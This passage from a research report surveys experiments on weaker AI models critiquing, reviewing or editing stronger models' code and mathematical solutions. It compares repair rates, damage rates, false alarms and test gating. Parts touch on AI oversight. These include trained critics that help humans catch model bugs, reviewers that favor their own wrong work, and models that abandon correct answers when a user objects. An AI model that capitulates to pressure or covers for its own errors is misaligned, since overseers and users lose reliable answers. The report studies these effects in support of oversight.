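Reviewers often suggest changes to code that they have not called faulty. CodeRabbit, a dedicated review product, labels many of its own comments by type. On pull requests by Codex, it labelled 29.9% of its comments as possible bugs, 29.2% as refactoring suggestions and 20.5% as minor points of style. By these labels, which nobody checked, about half of the comments concerned structure or style. An editor that had to act on every comment, as under Imbue's original instruction, would often risk damaging the code when there was no bug to repair.

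Even if these records included outcomes, they could not directly show what happens when a weaker model edits a stronger model's work. They list products, such as Codex and Copilot, but not the model that produced each patch or review. The product name doesn't identify the model, because a product can run on several models and different products can share the same one.

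## Whether weaker models can find the errors

Scores for finished edits don't show whether a repair failed because the model missed the bug or because it wrote a bad fix. This matters because a model that can find errors but not fix them could still write critiques for a stronger model.

Researchers can study finding errors and fixing them separately by having one model write the program, another criticize it, and a third revise it. Changing only the critic shows how much the quality of the critique matters, and changing only the reviser shows how much depends on writing the fix.

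Pan and colleagues used this design with code and varied the strength of the model in each role. They tested it on MBPP, on APPS (programming problems that range from beginner exercises to competition level) and on DS-1000 (data-science tasks). In some cases, critiques from weaker models were as useful as those from stronger ones. Feedback followed by revision consistently raised scores on APPS and DS-1000, but on MBPP it mainly helped when a weaker model had written the program. Strong models make few errors on such easy tasks, and MBPP's brief descriptions may also have made errors harder for the critiquing models to find, as Miller suggested for MBPP+. These are net gains, so they don't show how many correct programs the revisions broke.

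### Better critics or better revisers

An earlier experiment suggested that difficulty finding errors was the main limit on repair. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) ran each program on the task's tests. If it failed, a feedback model received the program and the error message and explained what was wrong. The model that wrote the program then tried to repair it. When models explained their own failures, the gains were modest. For GPT-4 on APPS, writing two programs and repairing each ten times did slightly worse than writing 22 programs from scratch.

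Better explanations helped considerably. Code Llama repaired more of its programs when GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 explained the failures, and GPT-3.5 repaired more when GPT-4 explained them. In a small study where human programmers wrote the explanations, the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

But in these experiments, tests had already shown that each program was faulty, so the critics did not have to decide whether it was, and no correct program was at risk of being broken. The critics were also stronger than the writers, whereas this report asks about weaker models checking stronger ones. And a good explanation can contain most of the fix, so the improvement may partly come from help with writing the fix.

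*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested 13 open-weight models with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, each both as a "student" that attempts a task and revises its answer and as a "teacher" that comments on the attempts. The tasks included olympiad mathematics and contest programming, and students had up to ten attempts. Stronger teachers sometimes produced larger gains, but the results depended more on the student than on the teacher. The study concludes that the main limit is the student's ability to use a diagnosis to get the next attempt right.

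The two findings are compatible. Olausson and colleagues showed that a better critique helps a given reviser, but they did not compare this with the effect of a better reviser. In the later study, the student also wrote the first attempt, so a strong student might have reached a high score with little help.

There is also direct evidence that weak revisers struggle to use feedback. *When Benchmarks Talk* (2025) found that, after a first round of feedback on their code, weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B often made many changes to a program's text that barely altered what it did. Stronger models such as GPT-4o could make small edits with large effects on the program's behavior.

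A weaker model is therefore probably more useful as a critic than as an editor, because a stronger reviser can make up for some of what the critique lacks. Weak navigators did little harm to GPT-4's programs, which is consistent with this. However, a weaker model can also write the fix when the critique is accurate, as Sonnet did with Imbue's firewall patch.

### Finding an error or solving the task again

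A reviewer can also correct an answer without finding the error in it, simply by solving the task again. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, separated these possibilities by giving the reviewer three versions of the same task:

- the task and the other model's draft, with instructions to review and improve it
- the task alone, to solve directly
- the task and an empty draft in the right format, with the same review instructions

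The study paired GPT-5 mini with Gemini Flash Lite and Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini, and had each model review the other's answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4o mini answered 33.3% correctly. After the stronger Gemini Flash reviewed its answers, the score rose to 87.4%. But Gemini Flash scored 89.9% when it answered the questions alone, so the gain did not depend on finding errors in the drafts.

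On LiveCodeBench, the stronger models scored higher when given the review instructions and an empty program than when they solved the problem directly, by 25.9 percentage points in one pair and 42.9 in the other, even though an empty program has no errors to find. Ning and colleagues suggest that the format prompted the models to complete the parts that handle input and output. The stronger models did worse with the weaker model's draft than with the empty program, perhaps because they kept too much of a bad design.

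With the roles reversed, a weaker model reviewed a stronger model's code. Working alone, the weaker models solved 7.3 and 15.6 percentage points fewer problems than the stronger models whose code they reviewed. They did better with the stronger model's draft than with an empty one. Ning and colleagues describe this as a benefit of strong drafts, but the benefit is to the reviewer. A reviewer can do much better with a draft than without one and still make that draft worse, so a team that already has the stronger model's draft needs to know whether the review improved it.

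### Reviewing work that its author considered finished

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) is the largest recent test of whether models can find each other's errors. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests built from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent receives each request in a new conversation and works on the code that resulted from the previous request. It can write and run its own tests, and it submits its work when it believes the request is complete. Hidden tests then score the work, but the agent never sees the score. On average, ten agents completed 95% of requests given individually but only 51% of the chains, because later work built on uncaught mistakes.

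Cuadron and Gupta then asked whether a second agent could catch those mistakes. They took 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models, all of which had failed the tests for the request or broken an earlier feature. They paired each one with a correct implementation from another attempt by the same model at the same request. All ten models reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written them. Reviewers could write and run tests, with a limit of 60 model calls per review, and could accept, reject or abstain.

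Reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The table lists seven of the ten reviewers, ordered by how many chains they completed as writers. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the reviewer rejected the wrong implementation and accepted the correct one.

| Reviewer | Chains completed | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Pairs judged correctly |
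|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 45.2% | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |

GPT-6 Astra caught far more wrong implementations than Opus 5.5, but only because it rejected most implementations. Given pairs of one correct and one wrong implementation, it judged both correctly in 8.6% of pairs, and its other rates imply that it got both wrong in about 7%. It gave both the same verdict in the rest. Opus 5.5 judged both correctly in 18.8% of pairs and got both wrong in about 4%, so it had some ability to tell correct implementations from wrong ones.

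An editor that acted on these verdicts would raise many false alarms. Suppose a writer produces 1,000 drafts and 95% of them are correct. At the rates in the table, Opus 5.5 would flag about 12 of the 50 faulty drafts and 74 of the 950 correct ones. Breaking more than about 16% of those 74 correct drafts would outweigh the benefit of fixing all 12 faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra would flag about 30 faulty drafts and 555 correct ones, so breaking more than about 5% of those correct drafts would outweigh fixing all 30.

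#### Does the strength of the reviewer or author matter?

The two best writers, Opus 5.5 and Opus 5, were also the best at telling wrong work from correct work. The other models ranked differently at writing and at judging. GPT-5.6 completed fewer chains than GPT-6 Astra but judged more pairs correctly, and Opus 4.8, the weakest writer, judged slightly better than Astra when both kinds of mistake count equally.

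Opus 4.8 comes closest to the case of a weaker model checking a stronger one, because the other nine models all completed more chains. It flagged only about 5% of the wrong implementations. An editor with that rate could repair at most about one faulty draft in 20, however well it wrote fixes. It also flagged very few correct implementations, so it would have little chance to damage working code. On this evidence, finding the errors would be the main obstacle to repair.

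The averages give equal weight to all ten models that wrote the code, so they do not show whether stronger models' mistakes were harder to find. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations but 75% of the other models'. This supports using a different model as the reviewer, although Opus 5.5 also wrote the best code, so its mistakes may have been harder to find.

The three GPT reviewers favored their own work more strongly. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. But each also rejected 45% to 61% of other models' correct implementations, compared with 14% to 34% of its own, so the reviewers were stricter with other models' code but not much better at judging it.

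#### Why running the code did not help

The reviewers ran their own tests in 94% to 98% of reviews, but these reviews were at most two percentage points more accurate than the full set of reviews. A test helps only if it checks what the task requires, and models often misjudged the requirements. In a related experiment, Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the request alone. The developers' own correct code passed only 30% to 56% of these test suites.

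The experiment was also deliberately hard. Each wrong implementation came from an agent that had tested its work and treated it as finished, so the agent had probably already fixed the mistakes that were easiest to catch. An editor reviewing a modern coding agent's work would face the same problem, but one reviewing an untested first draft might find more errors.

Some of the requests may also have been unclear. A language model wrote them from the developers' tests, and three other models checked them, but no person has yet done so. If a request leaves out a detail that the hidden tests require, a reviewer cannot know which version is correct. Each author passed the tests in another attempt, so the requests could be met, but the author may have guessed the missing detail.

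### Correct code that reviewers reject

With simpler programs, models catch most faults but also reject a lot of correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* gave five models more than 700 short tasks, each with one correct program and one with a known bug. The models judged each program from the task description, without running it. One prompt asked only for a verdict, and the other also asked the models to explain and fix any fault. The table shows the HumanEval results for the first prompt, then the second.

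| Reviewer | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% → 36.0% | 2.4% → 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 34.1% | 8.5% → 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.1% |

The second prompt is closer to what an editor does, since an editor has to fix a program as well as judge it. With that prompt, GPT-4o caught four more buggy programs but rejected 77 more correct ones. If it had been editing, it could have broken any of those 77 programs.

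When it gave only a verdict, Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, missed the most bugs and rejected the most correct programs, more than half of them. With the longer prompt it rejected 94% of buggy programs and 84% of correct ones, so its rejections were of little use in telling the two apart. On these tasks, unlike in BOBA-Bench, a much weaker model was clearly a worse reviewer.

When the models wrongly rejected programs, their reasons were mostly about what the code did. Of 4,190 such explanations, 48% cited a supposed logic error, often without an input that would show it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task, 13% cited a supposed boundary mistake, such as `<` instead of `<=`, and 12% were based on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Telling the models to ignore matters of taste would therefore prevent few of these false alarms, and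 editing the code in response to the others would change the program's behavior.

These models accepted few buggy programs, while most of the BOBA-Bench reviewers accepted nearly all of the wrong work. Differences in the bugs probably explain a large part of this gap. The bugs here were deliberate changes to short functions, while those in BOBA-Bench were real mistakes that the author's own tests had missed in larger projects. The models also differ, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the BOBA-Bench reviewers were much newer. The contrast supports the earlier call to test checkers on errors that writers really made.

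### Critiques that a person reads

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique code and so help people judge ChatGPT's answers. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and rate critiques by whether they caught those bugs, then used the ratings to train CriticGPT.

CriticGPT caught more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers from the same pool of contractors. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Even ChatGPT without the special training caught more bugs than the reviewers. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews and, to a lesser extent,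 their unfamiliarity with some of the subject matter.

Critic training also partly made up for a model's smaller size. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without it would need about 30 times as much initial training computation to match CriticGPT on hidden bugs. A model that is weaker at writing programs might therefore become a good critic. But the estimate is a rough extrapolation, and CriticGPT was trained on the same kind of hidden bugs it was tested on. Small models also struggled with the simpler task of telling whether a contractor had altered a program.

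The critics invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques included more real bugs but also more invented ones. Contractors who could start from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments. Their reviews were more complete than those by people alone and had fewer invented bugs than those by CriticGPT alone.

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that there was a serious problem. When a second contractor reviewed flawless-rated answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. CriticGPT was therefore useful for choosing which answers to recheck. But if an editor had automatically changed every answer it criticized,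 about three-quarters of the changes would have been to answers in which the contractor saw no serious problem.

A false comment wastes some of a human reader's time and may mislead them, but like the weak navigators' false alarms, it does not change the output by itself. A model can therefore be worth using as a critic even when its false-alarm rate would make it harmful as an editor.

### Is checking easier than writing?

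Much of the case for using weaker models as reviewers rests on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. McAleese and colleagues give this as a reason why training on human ratings works at all, but their results don't test it directly because they only compare how well models and people check work.

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* comes closer to testing whether checking is easier than solving. If it is, a model that fails a task should still often be able to explain what went wrong, and that explanation should help it more than trying again. The study found that the advantage of explanations over retrying was often small and varied considerably between types of task.

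A rough comparison on HumanEval also gives little support to the idea that judging programs is easier than writing them. With the short prompt, GPT-4o judged about 86% of the programs correctly, with correct and buggy programs given equal weight. GPT-4, an older model, wrote correct programs for 86.6% of the same problems in the pair-programming study. The scores are similar even though guessing would score 50% on the judging task and close to zero on the writing task.

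In BOBA-Bench, the same kinds of agents that completed 95% of single requests could barely tell wrong work from correct work. These results cover different sets of requests, so they may not be the even stronger evidence against the idea that they seem to be. The review used only requests that the author had failed at least once, and half of the implementations were wrong. A fairer test would compare how often each model solved a request with how often it correctly judged other models' solutions to it.

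Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it when there is a quick way to confirm it, as with a completed sudoku. A program is harder to check without reliable tests. One input that produces the wrong output shows that it is faulty, but to approve it, a reviewer has to be confident that no such input exists. This may be why reviewers tend either to accept nearly everything or to reject a great deal of correct code. Requiring a weaker critic to include an example input with each reported bug could make it more useful, because running the program on that input can show whether the bug is real.

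## Evidence from mathematical reasoning

Running a program can confirm that it returns the wrong output for a given input, but a written solution to a mathematics problem usually can't be checked this way. Although a benchmark can compare the final answer with the known one, software can't verify the steps before it unless someone first translates them into a formal language.

The steps of an argument also depend on each other more than the parts of a program do. Deleting the guard from the earlier median function broke it only for empty lists. But if a draft works out (7 + 5) × 3 − 8 line by line as 12, 36 and 28, and an editor changes the 12 to 13, the editor either leaves the later lines alone, which makes the solution inconsistent, or updates them, which makes them wrong too and changes the answer to 31. Correcting an early mistake likewise means redoing everything after it, so an editor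 that spots the mistake but can't finish the problem can't repair the solution.

An edit can also spoil an argument without changing the answer. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly criticize and revise their own solutions, and they print one example in full. In the problem, triangle ABC has AB equal to BC, so the angles at A and C are equal. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters at first used this correctly and got the right answer, 28°. In the next round it added a muddled step, then criticized that step by citing a right angle that the problem does not mention. Finally, it rebuilt the solution on the claim that the angles at B and C are equal, which does not follow. The answer was still 28°, so the scoring did not detect the error. Bilal and colleagues describe the rebuilt version as the first valid argument in the sequence.

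The repair and damage rates below therefore describe answers, and the arguments behind them may be better or worse.

### When the weaker model gives the final answer

Reitich's arithmetic problems come closest to testing how a weaker model affects a stronger model's mathematics. Llama 3.2 was much stronger than Mistral there, but it did worse on the 500 problems when it could see Mistral's worked solutions.

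Reitich also ran the experiment in the other direction. Mistral solved each problem with Llama's worked solution in view and got 426 right, or 85.2%. Compared with its own earlier answers, Mistral corrected 263 of 327 wrong ones and broke 10 of 173 right ones. A team that already had Llama's solutions would instead treat them as the drafts that Mistral replaced, and by that comparison the number of correct answers rose from 419 to 426.

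Mistral could have broken many of Llama's right answers and still produced that net gain of seven. It might have corrected seven wrong answers and broken no right ones, or corrected all 81 wrong answers and broken 74 right ones. The damage rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 17.7%, because the published counts pair Mistral's final answers with its own earlier ones, not with Llama's. GPT-4's GSM8K scores left the same kind of gap, but here Reitich has released the item-level records, so someone could count how many right answers Mistral broke.

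Reitich repeated the experiment on two more batches of 500 problems. The published rates imply these numbers of correct answers:

| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch | Total of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral alone | 173 | 172 | 151 | 496 |
| Llama alone | 419 | 430 | 425 | 1,274 |
| Llama, with its own solution in view | 411 | 420 | 412 | 1,243 |
| Llama, with Mistral's solution in view | 337 | 321 | 315 | 973 |
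| Mistral, with Llama's solution in view | 426 | 431 | 430 | 1,287 |

Mistral's final answers beat Llama's in every batch, but by only 13 problems overall. More usefully, Mistral did not lower the stronger model's score, although it solved just a third of the problems alone. It also did better with Llama's solutions than Llama did. On a second attempt with its own solution in view, Llama corrected 17 answers and made 48 correct ones wrong.

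Mistral probably copied most of what it was given, since it could rarely have reached those answers alone. Its instructions were to solve the problem, with no mention of errors or edits. Asking it to look for mistakes might have made it depart from Llama's solutions more often, as the error-seeking prompt did when Yang and colleagues gave it to Llama 3. The result therefore shows that a weak model can leave good work largely intact when it is not prompted to change it, which is a different task from repair.

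The loss in the opposite direction grew quickly as problems got harder. The table gives the share of correct answers at each level of nesting, averaged over the three batches.

| Level | Mistral alone | Llama alone | Llama, with Mistral's solution in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 94.7% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 30.0% | 93.7% | 83.7% |
| 3 | 17.7% | 86.3% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 11.3% | 81.0% | 47.7% |
| 5 | 13.7% | 69.0% | 34.7% |

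Mistral was wrong on 70% of the problems at level 2, but its solutions lowered Llama's accuracy by only 10 percentage points. At level 4, Mistral was wrong on 89% and Llama's accuracy fell by 33 points. Mistral's higher error rate can't fully explain the larger drop. Llama may have detected wrong solutions more reliably when the calculation was short, but the experiment did not test this.

The stronger model lost half of its score at level 5 even though it decided the final answer, which limits the case for letting a weaker model comment while the stronger one writes. However, Mistral supplied a complete rival solution, which is easier to copy than a critique of a particular step.

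### An editor that checks first

Reitich also tested real editing. Qwen 2.5 received a solution by Llama or Mistral, decided whether it was correct, and solved the problem itself if it judged the solution wrong. The test added 100 pairs of linear equations to each batch, for 1,800 problems in total. In separate runs, Qwen only judged whether the solution was correct. The counts below are again calculated from the published rates.

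| | Llama's drafts | Mistral's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before editing | 1,464 (81.3%) | 502 (27.9%) |
| Wrong drafts repaired | 236 of 336 (70.2%) | 1,069 of 1,298 (82.4%) |
| Correct drafts broken | 18 of 1,464 (1.2%) | 4 of 502 (0.8%) |
| Correct after editing | 1,682 (93.4%) | 1,567 (87.1%) |
| Wrong drafts accepted, verdict only | 174 of 336 (51.8%) | 304 of 1,298 (23.4%) |
| Correct drafts rejected, verdict only | 65 of 1,464 (4.4%) | 127 of 502 (25.3%) |

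At the rates for Llama's drafts, Qwen's editing would keep helping until the writer was right about 98% of the time. No editor of programs in the earlier experiments came close to that threshold. But Qwen was probably the stronger model in both pairings, since it had about 14 billion parameters, roughly twice as many as either writer. The main results give no score for Qwen working alone, so they don't confirm this. The experiment therefore shows what a capable editor can do with simple arithmetic but provides little evidence about a weaker one.

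Qwen edited Llama's and Mistral's solutions to the same problems under the same instructions, so the comparison bears on whether a stronger writer's errors are harder to fix. Qwen repaired a smaller share of Llama's errors than of Mistral's, and when it only gave verdicts, it accepted Llama's wrong answers at more than twice the rate it accepted Mistral's. Both differences are too large to be due to chance, and they match what Zhou and colleagues found when models judged each other's solutions. However, Llama failed on harder questions than Mistral did. Comparing only the problems that both failed would show how much of the gap comes from the questions.

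Qwen was also better at repair than its verdicts suggested. It rejected only about 48% of Llama's wrong answers when asked for a verdict, but repaired 70% when it could also solve the problem. Li's results for Claude 3 Haiku showed the same pattern.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers did surprisingly little harm. Qwen rejected a quarter of Mistral's correct answers when it only gave verdicts, but broke fewer than 1% of them when it edited. An editor that wrongly rejects an arithmetic answer and solves the problem again will often get the same number. Wrongly rejecting a program is riskier, because the replacement has to handle every input that the original handled.

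### Short patches in a stronger model's reasoning

A weaker model could also contribute a few sentences and leave the rest to the stronger model. *Woodpecker Distillation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B as the stronger model and Gemma-3-4B as the weaker one. The two are similar in size, but Qwen solved 53.4% of 1,763 competition-style problems and Gemma solved 36.8%.

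The experiment used only problems that Qwen had failed. For each one, Qwen's reasoning was cut off partway through, Gemma wrote a short patch to follow it, and Qwen continued from there. For comparison, Qwen also continued from the same point without a patch. A problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts reached the right answer.

Qwen solved 24.2% of its failed problems (about 199 of 822) without a patch and 26.2% (about 215) with one. The gain was larger on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but those 4.8 percentage points represent one more problem out of 21. Most of the successes needed only more attempts, although Wang and colleagues conclude that a weaker model's patches can frequently repair these failures. The patches may also have led Qwen away from some answers it would otherwise have found, which the totals would not show.

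Qwen had already failed every problem in the trial, so the trial can't measure how often a patch damages correct reasoning. Inserting a patch into reasoning that was heading toward the right answer could lead the model to a wrong one, as Mistral's solutions did with Llama.

The second part of the study shows that individual patches were unreliable. Wang and colleagues wanted to train Qwen on the effect of good patches, so they generated several at the same point and used a program to compare each resulting answer with the known one. They kept a point only if at least one patch led to a right answer and at least one to a wrong answer. At these points, the same weak model, given the same reasoning, produced both helpful and harmful advice, and telling them apart required the answer key.

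Checking also took 1,182 seconds of an average training step, or 86% of the time, while writing the patches took eight seconds. A weaker model can produce suggestions quickly, but a user without the answer key would still have to work out which ones to follow.

After this training, Qwen worked without patches and its average score rose from 53.4% to 54.8%. When Qwen wrote the patches itself, the score stayed at 53.4%, which suggests that a different model's mistakes and ideas helped. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen on the successful patches alone, without contrasting them with unsuccessful ones, the score fell to 22.1%.

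### Does damage fall as models get larger?

If larger models do less damage when they revise, a small editor is risky even if it finds many errors. Most of the evidence again comes from models revising their own answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the editor's strength.

Zhang reports how many wrong answers two models repaired, and how many correct ones they broke, on the 1,319 GSM8K problems. Llama 3.1 8B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 each broke 44 correct answers, which was 19.1% of the 230 that Llama had right at first and 4.2% of the larger model's 1,049. Llama repaired 381 wrong answers (35.0%) and the larger model repaired 130 (48.1%). At these rates, Llama's revisions would stop improving accuracy once the model that wrote the answers was right about 65% of the time, and the larger model's would at about 92%. Either reviser would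 therefore lower the accuracy of a model that is right 95% of the time.

Llama's figures call for caution because it got only 17.4% of the problems right at first, whereas its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 71.0% on the same benchmark in the study by Yang and colleagues. Many of its first answers may have failed because they hit the length limit or because the scoring program could not parse them, and a second attempt could fix those without any better reasoning. The two models differ in training as well as size. Revision lowered accuracy for 10 of the 28 models that Zhang tested on GSM8K.

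A related pattern appears when a model faces a user's doubt about its answer rather than an instruction to revise it. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then responded with an objection, such as a plain expression of doubt or a claim that an expert disagreed. They compared how often the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one with how often they switched from wrong to right.

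For Qwen2.5, the ratio of losses to recoveries fell from 5.0 at half a billion parameters to 0.7 at 14 billion. For Llama, it fell from 3.6 at one billion to 1.0 at eight billion. Aamir and Bin Adil had predicted that losses would exceed recoveries at every size, so the larger models did better than expected.

The recovery figures may rest on few cases. The study selected questions that each model appeared to answer correctly, but some of those answers failed a stricter check. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, 381 questions passed the first check and 345 passed the second, which would leave only about 36 wrong answers to recover.

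How often a small model changes its answer when a user objects doesn't show how often it would break a stronger model's solution. An objection pushes the model to change its answer whether or not the answer is right, and the model can give in without checking anything. When a model edits another model's draft, no user is objecting and it has no earlier answer of its own to keep or abandon.

### Voting over several revisions

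Voting across several revised solutions may help when single revisions are unreliable. In experiments by Bilal and colleagues, each model wrote eight solutions to a problem, put each through four rounds of criticism and revision, and the most common final answer became its answer. Individual revisions did more harm than good for some models in some rounds, but the vote usually improved the result.

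In the triangle problem, for instance, one of the eight solutions had reached the correct answer, 28°, by the second round but changed it to 112° in the fourth, and the model's own critique did not flag the error. Two others ended on different wrong answers. The remaining five agreed on 28°, so the change did not affect the outcome.

The gains were largest for the weakest model. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.4% with voting over eight unrevised solutions and 58.0% with voting over revised ones. A mathematics version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters rose from 79.0% to 81.6%. These comparisons used equal numbers of solutions, but revision took much more computation.

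Most of the small model's gain came from continuing or redoing the work, and little came from finding errors. When Bilal and colleagues had the model revise without the critique, it still scored 55.6%.

None of these experiments used voting to choose among a weaker model's revisions of a stronger model's solutions. Voting would help if the weaker model's mistakes varied between revisions, because scattered wrong answers rarely win. But if the weaker model misunderstood the problem in the same way each time, its wrong answer would win and replace the stronger model's correct one.

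## How tests and other outside checks change the result

Before the edit, test results can show the editor what failed, for example that the earlier median function returned 3.5 for `[4, 1, 3, 2]`. After the edit, a script can rerun the tests and keep the original draft if the edited version fails. Showing the failure mainly raises the repair rate, and keeping the draft mainly lowers the damage rate, so a team might want to do both.

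### Telling the editor what failed

Cuadron and Gupta tested how much information an agent needs to repair code that failed BOBA-Bench's hidden tests. One message said only that outside verification had failed. Another also named the failing tests. Agents received the message either in the conversation where they had written the code or in a new one that contained only the request, the code and the message. The table gives the share of failures repaired.

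| Message | Same conversation | New conversation |
|---|---|---|
| "Failed", once | 29–45% (five models) | 13–17% (two models) |
| "Failed", repeated | 54–59% after eight rounds (two models) | 14–29% after four rounds (two models) |
| Failing tests named, once | 46–47% (two models) | 27–45% (six models) |

The agents were repairing their own work, so none of these figures come from a weaker model editing a stronger model's output. The repairs made in new conversations are closer to that case, because the agent, like a separate editor, started without the reasoning behind the draft.

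In the same conversation, naming the tests once repaired about as many failures as three rounds of the bare message. In new conversations, naming them once repaired more failures than four rounds of the bare message for the two models tested both ways. The agents also broke more there, apparently because they changed more code. Claude Opus 5.5 broke a previously passing test in 12.0% of rounds with named tests and 7.2% without, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 12.6% and 4.9%. Naming the tests was still worthwhile, since Opus made about 3.7 repairs for each round that broke something when it knew the names and 2.3 when it didn't.

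In a further trial, agents received the bare message in a new conversation after every failed request except the last. The share of 20-request chains they completed rose by 1 to 22 percentage points across ten models, though the gain could be due to chance for three of them. The share of chains in which a passing test broke at some point also rose, by 3 to 9 points. Every repair stayed in the code, even if it had broken something.

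Cuadron and Gupta also sent false alarms about work that had passed. In the same conversation, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra broke the work in only 1.4% and 1.7% of these rounds. In new conversations, when one in ten correct submissions received a false alarm, five models broke the work in 3.5% to 11.4% of rounds.

From this we can estimate what would happen if a model's review triggered the repairs. At the rates in the earlier review experiment, GPT-6 Astra would flag about 30 of 50 faulty drafts and 555 of 950 correct ones. In new conversations it broke about 4% of correct work after a false alarm, and it repaired 35.6% of failures when it knew which tests had failed. At those rates, it would repair about 11 drafts and break about 22. The real result would probably be worse, because a reviewer can't say which hidden tests failed.

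### Which errors feedback helps with

Execution feedback helps most when the error message points to the fault. In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) had models with 1 to 3 billion parameters write short Python programs, run them against the benchmark's tests and revise the ones that failed. Up to three revisions raised Llama 3.2 3B's score on HumanEval from 46.7% to 57.3%. The models fixed 25% to 67% of programs that crashed because they used an undefined name, depending on the benchmark and the pair of models. When a program ran but gave the wrong answer, they fixed only 4% to 35%.

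The errors left in a strong writer's drafts are probably more often of the second kind. Zhou and colleagues found fewer surface errors in stronger models' solutions, and a writer that can run its own code will detect most crashes. Execution feedback may therefore help a weaker editor less on such drafts than these results suggest.

McAndrews found no detectable difference in final scores when a smaller model wrote the drafts. With Llama as the editor, the HumanEval score was 57.1% for drafts by Qwen2.5 1.5B and 57.3% for Llama's own. The editor was never smaller than the writer, so the comparison does not show how a small editor would handle a much stronger model's work.

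Detailed feedback can make up for a large gap between models. In *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), CodeLlama 7B solved 21.8% of a set of Python problems on its first attempt and 55.2% after up to ten rounds of expert-style comments. GPT-4 solved 46.0% on its first attempt, but reached 92.5% with the same kind of help. GPT-4o wrote the comments with access to the correct solution, which a team using a weaker model to check a stronger one usually doesn't have.

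### How many rounds are worth paying for

The first few rounds of repair bring most of the gain. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran up to ten rounds with three inexpensive models in several tools that write code, write tests or translate programs between languages. The first three or four rounds produced most of the improvement, and gains fell to almost nothing after the fifth to seventh. Gains with the bare message in BOBA-Bench levelled off similarly, and no round after the fourth repaired more than another 3% of the failures.

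A large gain in the first repair round can simply mean that the model received information late. Kiecker and colleagues studied one tool in two versions. When the first prompt included the tests, the first repair round raised the number of solved tasks by 4.6%. When the first prompt left them out, that round raised the number almost tenfold, because the model was learning what the tests required. The two versions behaved similarly in later rounds. An editor that sees tests the writer never saw has the same advantage, which should not be counted as repair skill when the two are compared.

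### Keeping the draft unless the edit passes

Suppose that a script accepts an edit only if it passes the available tests, and otherwise keeps the draft. Let k be the share of breakages that the tests catch and a the share of repairs that they let through. The repair rate becomes a × r and the damage rate becomes (1 − k) × d, so editing now helps only if:

a × r > (1 − k) × d × p/(1 − p)

When Codex edited Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13. If the tests let all 3 repairs through, they would have to catch 10 of the 13 breakages, or about 77%, to keep the score from falling. If they blocked one repair, they would have to catch 11.

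The tests must catch a larger share of the editor's breakages when the writer is stronger. The table shows the share they must catch for editing to break even, using the editor from the earlier example, which has a repair rate of 40% and a damage rate of 3%.

| Baseline p | All repairs let through | Three-quarters let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 30% | 47% |
| 0.97 | 59% | 69% |
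| 0.99 | 87% | 90% |

A gate can also do harm by blocking repairs. Zhang separates two comparisons, where N is the number of drafts:

- gain over leaving every draft alone = (repairs accepted − breakages accepted) / N
- gain over accepting every edit = (breakages blocked − repairs blocked) / N

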